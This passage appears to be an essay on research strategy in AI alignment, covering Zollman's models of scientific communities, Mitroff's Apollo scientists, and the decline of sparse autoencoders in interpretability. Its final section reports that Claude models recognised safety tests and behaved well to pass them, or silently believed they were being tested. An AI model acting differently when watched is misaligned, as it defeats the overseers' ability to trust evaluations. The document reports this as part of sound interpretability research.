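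Suppose ten scientists agree that approach A has a 60% chance of success and approach B a 30% chance, and that those who worked on a successful approach share one prize equally. If all ten work on A, each expects 6% of a prize, and the first to move to B expects 30%. Others gain by following until seven work on A and three on B. If those numbers give each approach its full chance, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds rises from 60% to 72%. The scientists agree about the odds throughout, so a field can spread its work across approaches without its members having independent views. The method fails if the rewards go to the wrong people, such as those with the best connections.

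Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, modeled how scientists learn from one another. In his 2010 model, a group chooses between two methods whose true success rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point. Each scientist starts with a random record of imaginary past trials for each method, and expects a method with 3 successes and 1 failure to work 75% of the time. In every round, each scientist runs 1,000 trials of the method they think is better, then adds the results to their record, along with the results of everyone they are in contact with. The simulation runs for 10,000 rounds, and the group succeeds if everyone ends up using the better method.

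Scientists in the model learn about a method only while somebody is using it. If the better method gives unlucky results early on and everyone sees them, they may all abandon it and never find out that they were wrong. Zollman found that groups in which each scientist saw only two neighbours' results were more likely to succeed than groups in which everyone saw everything. Misleading results spread more slowly, so somebody was usually still using the better method when its results improved.

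Strong starting opinions can have the same effect. A scientist who starts with 3,000 imaginary successes and 1,000 failures expects the method to work 75% of the time, as does one who starts with three successes and one failure. If the method then works 500 times in 1,000, the first scientist's estimate falls only to 70%, while the second's falls to 50.1%. When Zollman made the starting opinions very strong, the fully connected groups did best. But when he combined strong opinions with limited communication, too little evidence reached each scientist to change their mind, and the groups often failed to agree by the end.

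| | Each scientist sees two neighbours' results | Everyone sees all results |
|---|---|---|
| Weak starting opinions | The group usually keeps both methods going long enough | The group may drop the better method too soon |
| Very strong starting opinions | The group often fails to agree in time | The group keeps both methods going, then agrees |

A group therefore needs transient diversity, which means disagreement that lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends. This does not excuse the scientists Hamming criticised for believing too much. Zollman's stubborn scientists count every unfavourable result in full and change their minds once enough of these results accumulate. If they forgot unfavourable results, they would never change their minds, and the group would never agree. So each member still has to follow Darwin's rule of writing down contrary evidence, even if the group as a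 whole balances belief and doubt.

### How far the model applies to alignment

Later checks weakened the finding about communication. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of settings, mostly in a simpler version he had published in 2007. Limited communication helped only when learning was hard, with few scientists, small batches of data and two methods of nearly equal quality. In groups of ten, the benefit was under 2 percentage points when the methods' success rates were 50% and 51%, and it disappeared once the better method reached 52.5%. In groups of 100 with nearly equal methods, full communication led to the right answer 99.12% of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. Limited communication raised this to 100% but took 1,977 rounds.

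Transient diversity was needed in every model that Rosenstock and colleagues discussed. They thought keeping good data from people was a worse way to get it than, for example, having some scientists who are stubborn or like to explore, or requiring more evidence before anyone drops a theory. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea to many other ways of improving a group's solutions, all of which take time.

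Zollman's historical example has held up less well. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people, because he had used an unsuitable stain. Zollman argued that because this study was widely accepted, researchers neglected the correct theory, that bacteria cause most peptic ulcers, until the 1980s. For *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed them in any detail, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a related term. Researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer published. Radomski and colleagues also pointed out that when a mistaken result circulates widely, more people have a chance to find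 the mistake. The scientists in Zollman's model can't do this, because they accept every result they see.

Alignment has some of the features that make learning hard in these models. Evidence about which agendas will work is scarce, and good ones are hard to tell from bad. But Zollman's scientists all test the same two methods and can count their successes, whereas alignment researchers often disagree about what would count as success. Diversity also takes time, which is a bigger problem for people who think they have only a few years. The model is a reason to worry about early agreement in alignment, but nobody could use it to calculate how many groups the field needs.

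Counting organisations would probably overstate the number of independent views. The scientists in Zollman's model draw their starting opinions independently, and both of his remedies only preserve those initial differences. Ten organisations whose founders learned the subject from the same two people may have only about two independent views. Separate groups can also put their effort into the same technique, as several did with sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool.

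This is a better argument for the inside-view norm than the claim that each person's view is likely to be true. Nanda accepted that independent thinkers help the community by noticing what others miss, but thought this deserved at most 5% of his effort. That share may be right for one person but too low for the field, because most of the benefit goes to other people. The field needs enough people with independent views to start and lead different agendas, and the people who carry out the work need to know the model behind it well enough to notice when something doesn't fit. An engineer or research assistant can do that with someone else's model.

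## Two cases of committed researchers: lunar science and sparse autoencoders

Knowing a theory well can help researchers notice what doesn't fit it, but if they are attached to the theory, they may carry on anyway. Two groups of researchers offer some evidence on whether commitment is worth that risk. One studied the moon rocks brought back by the Apollo missions, and the other worked on sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting what happens inside neural networks.

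### The Apollo moon scientists

Ian Mitroff, then at the University of Pittsburgh's business school, interviewed 42 prestigious lunar scientists four times each, between missions from Apollo 11 to Apollo 16. His paper *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974) argues that science has conflicting norms, some rooted in its impersonal character and others in its personal character.

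Mitroff explained in *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* that he identified the most committed scientists by asking the group which colleagues were most attached to their pet hypotheses about the moon and least likely to give them up because of the Apollo data. Three names came up repeatedly. Over the three years, the group saw virtually no change in the views those three were known for.

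Nearly everyone Mitroff interviewed laughed at the idea of the dispassionate scientist, and many thought commitment was good. One said that without it nobody would have the energy to fight the physical and bureaucratic problems of collecting data on the moon. Another said that unbiased scientists would leave many sides of an argument unheard. Others said that people ignore neutral statements, so scientists have to state their views more strongly in public than they hold them.

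The point about energy is close to Hamming's view that scientists who doubt too much never start. The point about argument is close to Kuhn's view that the balance between belief and doubt can be left to the group. The point about publicity has little to do with belief. A scientist who exaggerates a theory to get a hearing may privately have only modest confidence in it, so colleagues who judged commitment from public statements may partly have been judging salesmanship. One of the scientists who defended commitment also admitted a drawback, that people subconsciously give less priority to data that go against them.

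Mitroff then had the group rate the three committed scientists, two other colleagues and themselves on seven-point scales between opposite adjectives. These were the average ratings on three of his ten scales:

| Person rated | Brilliant or dull | Creative or unimaginative | Rigid or flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three most committed scientists | One extremely brilliant, two markedly | One extremely creative, two markedly | Two moderately rigid, one in the middle |
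| A scientist who did both experiments and modest theorising | Markedly brilliant | Markedly creative | Moderately flexible |
| A cautious data-gatherer, typical of the programme | In the middle | In the middle | Moderately rigid |
| The raters themselves | In the middle | Moderately creative | Markedly flexible |

Mitroff concluded that great scientists are likely to be more creative than others and also more rigidly committed to their ideas. His ratings only weakly support the claim about rigidity. The typical data-gatherer was rated as rigid as two of the famous theorists, and the scientist in the second row was rated as brilliant as two of them but fairly flexible. The raters also thought themselves more flexible than all five of their colleagues, which suggests that people are poor judges of their own rigidity.

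Peer ratings measure reputation, and people asked to name a stubborn colleague will think of a famous one before an obscure one. Stubborn scientists with no good ideas may therefore have been missed. Envy and admiration may also have affected the ratings, since some of the group called the three a lunatic fringe and others called them the creative vanguard of the profession. Neither ratings nor interviews can show whether commitment produced anyone's ideas, or whether those ideas were right about the moon. Mitroff accepted that many of the reasons the scientists gave might be rationalisations.

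### Why researchers invested in sparse autoencoders

A neural network processes text or images as long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers hoped that each neuron, a single unit of the network, would stand for one concept. But many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. For example, one well-known neuron in an image model responded to both the fronts of cars and the faces of cats.

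The leading explanation was *superposition*, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping patterns. For example, two neurons can store three concepts as the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three evenly spaced directions. The patterns can be told apart as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But all three patterns involve the first neuron, so someone who studies it alone won't find a single clear meaning.

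A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo this packing. It converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and then uses them to approximate the original activations. Its training penalises reconstruction errors and the number of latents active at once, so only a few are active for any piece of text. If superposition is right and the training works, each latent should stand for one concept.

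Some researchers hoped to list every concept in a model this way, including dangerous ones that nobody had thought to look for. A complete list would be so valuable for safety that even a modest chance of getting it could justify a large investment. Studying neurons directly looked hopeless by comparison. In 2023, Anthropic had neurons in a small language model rated for how understandable they were, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14.

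Researchers recorded evidence that didn't fit the theory as they worked. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activations at just one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many outsiders had missed this because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. Nanda replied that this seemed true, but guessed that the autoencoders could still be useful.

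Other observations about the latents also fit the theory poorly. A latent for one broad concept in a small autoencoder could split into several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder, so it was unclear which set was the real one. A latent could also fail to activate on an input that matched its concept because a more specific latent activated instead. For instance, a latent for words that begin with S might not activate on "short" if there was a separate latent for "short". Weak activations often made no sense. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) collected more of these flaws. None of them refuted superposition, and researchers could hope to fix each one with better training.

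### Tests against simpler methods

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the Google DeepMind interpretability team that Nanda leads published a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful. They reasoned that a tool with a great future should already make possible something that was hard without it. They chose to test detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, because they thought autoencoders might do better than other methods there.

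The training set had 4,046 prompts for Google's Gemma 2 model. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to trick a model into complying. The team tested its detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

The simple baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The competing probes used only one or a few of an autoencoder's latents. The team expected the linear probe to do at least as well on familiar kinds of prompt, but thought the autoencoder probes might do better on new ones, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

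The opposite happened. On a scale where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one, the linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on new ones. Probes with a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoders' reconstructions scored up to 0.048 lower on new prompts, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost relevant information.

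The autoencoders did help the team find a mistake in its data. One of the best latents for separating the two kinds of prompt seemed to detect question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. The team cleaned up this and similar differences before the final comparison, and the cleanup also helped the linear probe.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes on many more datasets. They chose difficult conditions in which autoencoders might do well, but on average the autoencoder probes did worse than ordinary logistic regression in every condition. Simple methods could also find flaws in datasets. The paper is not fully independent evidence, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote it and may have brought the same assumptions about what makes a test fair.

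*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead used artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried found only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right concepts.

DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. The team kept them as one tool among several and said it might return to the research if someone made progress on the autoencoders' main problems.

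Nanda told Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, that he had not made such a drastic change on the basis of one experiment alone. Like the researcher in the worked example, he had been adding up things that didn't fit. Several attempts to use autoencoders had failed, the tool's flaws had accumulated, and the few successes seemed narrow or contrived. He thought that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, good uses shouldn't be so hard to find. He admitted that his own team's experiment was the most emotionally striking part of the evidence.

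Marks objected that the experiment did not test the main claims about autoencoders, because even a perfect one, with a clean latent for every concept in the model, might not produce a classifier that works better on new prompts. In hindsight, Smith and colleagues had also become much less sure that it should. The objection weakens the result as evidence about whether latents match real concepts, but it doesn't make autoencoders more useful for detecting harmful prompts, since the linear probe works better and takes less compute. Nanda also thought the size of the gap suggested that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts.

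### Whether the doubt came too late

On a favourable reading, the researchers did what Hamming recommended. They believed in the tool enough to build it and learn how it behaved, and they discussed its faults in public. DeepMind's team then set a test, said what result it expected, and changed course when that prediction was wrong. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the Kantamneni paper, says the team had "really wanted SAEs to win". The team published its negative results anyway.

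A critic would say that someone should have run the simple baselines much sooner. Sparse autoencoders had been the hot topic in the field for about a year and a half, yet *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that few papers had rigorously compared them with standard methods. Most measured things like reconstruction error instead. Promising results repeatedly misled the Kantamneni team, then disappeared when the team looked hard for a strong baseline. Some researchers had found in 2023 that simple linear methods worked well, one of them recalled in the comments on DeepMind's post, but the results appeared only as a figure in another paper.

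The critical reading is more convincing. A linear probe takes little work, and researchers could have compared one with an autoencoder before 2025. They did keep track of misfits, as the favourable reading says, but they found most of them by studying the autoencoders themselves. Darwin's rule can't make up for this, because someone who never tries the simpler method has no contrary result to write down. Researchers committed to a tool therefore need to look for contrary evidence as well as write it down.

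Still, DeepMind's team changed its plans, whereas the three committed lunar scientists apparently never changed their views. Attachment may partly explain the difference. Mitroff found that scientists identified theories with particular people, so disproving a theory also discredited its advocate. The DeepMind team could drop a tool and remain respected interpretability researchers.

### A failed tool and a doubtful theory

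Sparse autoencoders could fail even if superposition is true. Smith and colleagues suggested that theirs might have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly. If so, better training could help. Alternatively, "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder wouldn't isolate it.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the theory directly, arguing that he and other researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the circuit that introduced the idea, in which an image model seemed to spread the concept of a car across unrelated dog neurons. He now says that no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons, and that he never saw another example. He blames the muddled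 neurons in that model mostly on poor design and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, he found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when they activate in a given direction, often with related offshoots. He thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated jobs got that way by expanding to related inputs during training. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" expanded to cover "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explanation first appeared in what he calls a forgotten subsection of a 2021 paper he worked on. It is a good example of what Hamming warned about, because the clue to a rival theory was in print for years while researchers built tools based on the old one.

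Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. But Shone and Dunlap (2026) found supporting evidence in work for an Anthropic fellowship, which they report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were spread across many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also found neurons predictable and easy to describe, though these researchers work with Cammarata at Goodfire. The commentator testingthewaters (2026) noted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether this holds for those laboratories' private designs.

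Sparse autoencoders could also remain useful if superposition is false, because sorting activations into groups can reveal patterns regardless of what caused them. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that autoencoders are good at discovering unknown concepts but less good at acting on known ones, and that most of the negative results concern known ones. DeepMind's question-mark latent fits this argument. It is a reasonable case for continuing some of the work, provided researchers compare autoencoders with other discovery methods, but it doesn't restore the hope of a complete list of a model's concepts.

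### From ambitious to pragmatic interpretability

DeepMind's team later changed its whole strategy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and seven colleagues described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks towards solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on tasks they can test today. One of their examples is Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model at first showed no misaligned behaviour. It had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers partly suppressed this recognition by subtracting a pattern from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time, according to the paper.

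People who favour ambitious work reply that looking for principled approaches often generates more ideas than looking for the method that takes the least effort and mostly works. The pragmatic approach can also hide flaws. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind post, criticises the post for never explaining how researchers would notice that a test task had stopped tracking their real goal. A team committed to such a task could make steady progress on it for months while learning nothing useful about safety, so it needs a list of misfits as much as a team committed to a theory does.

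Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, and that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but Lindsey also stressed urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less about its thinking from what it writes. A team in this position can reasonably leave an agenda without losing confidence in the theory behind it, because results that arrive too late are much less useful.

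Some newer work keeps the goal of sparse autoencoders but changes the method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct them from the description. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Kantamneni, who had wanted sparse autoencoders to win but helped show that they hadn't, was working on the same problem a year later with a different tool.
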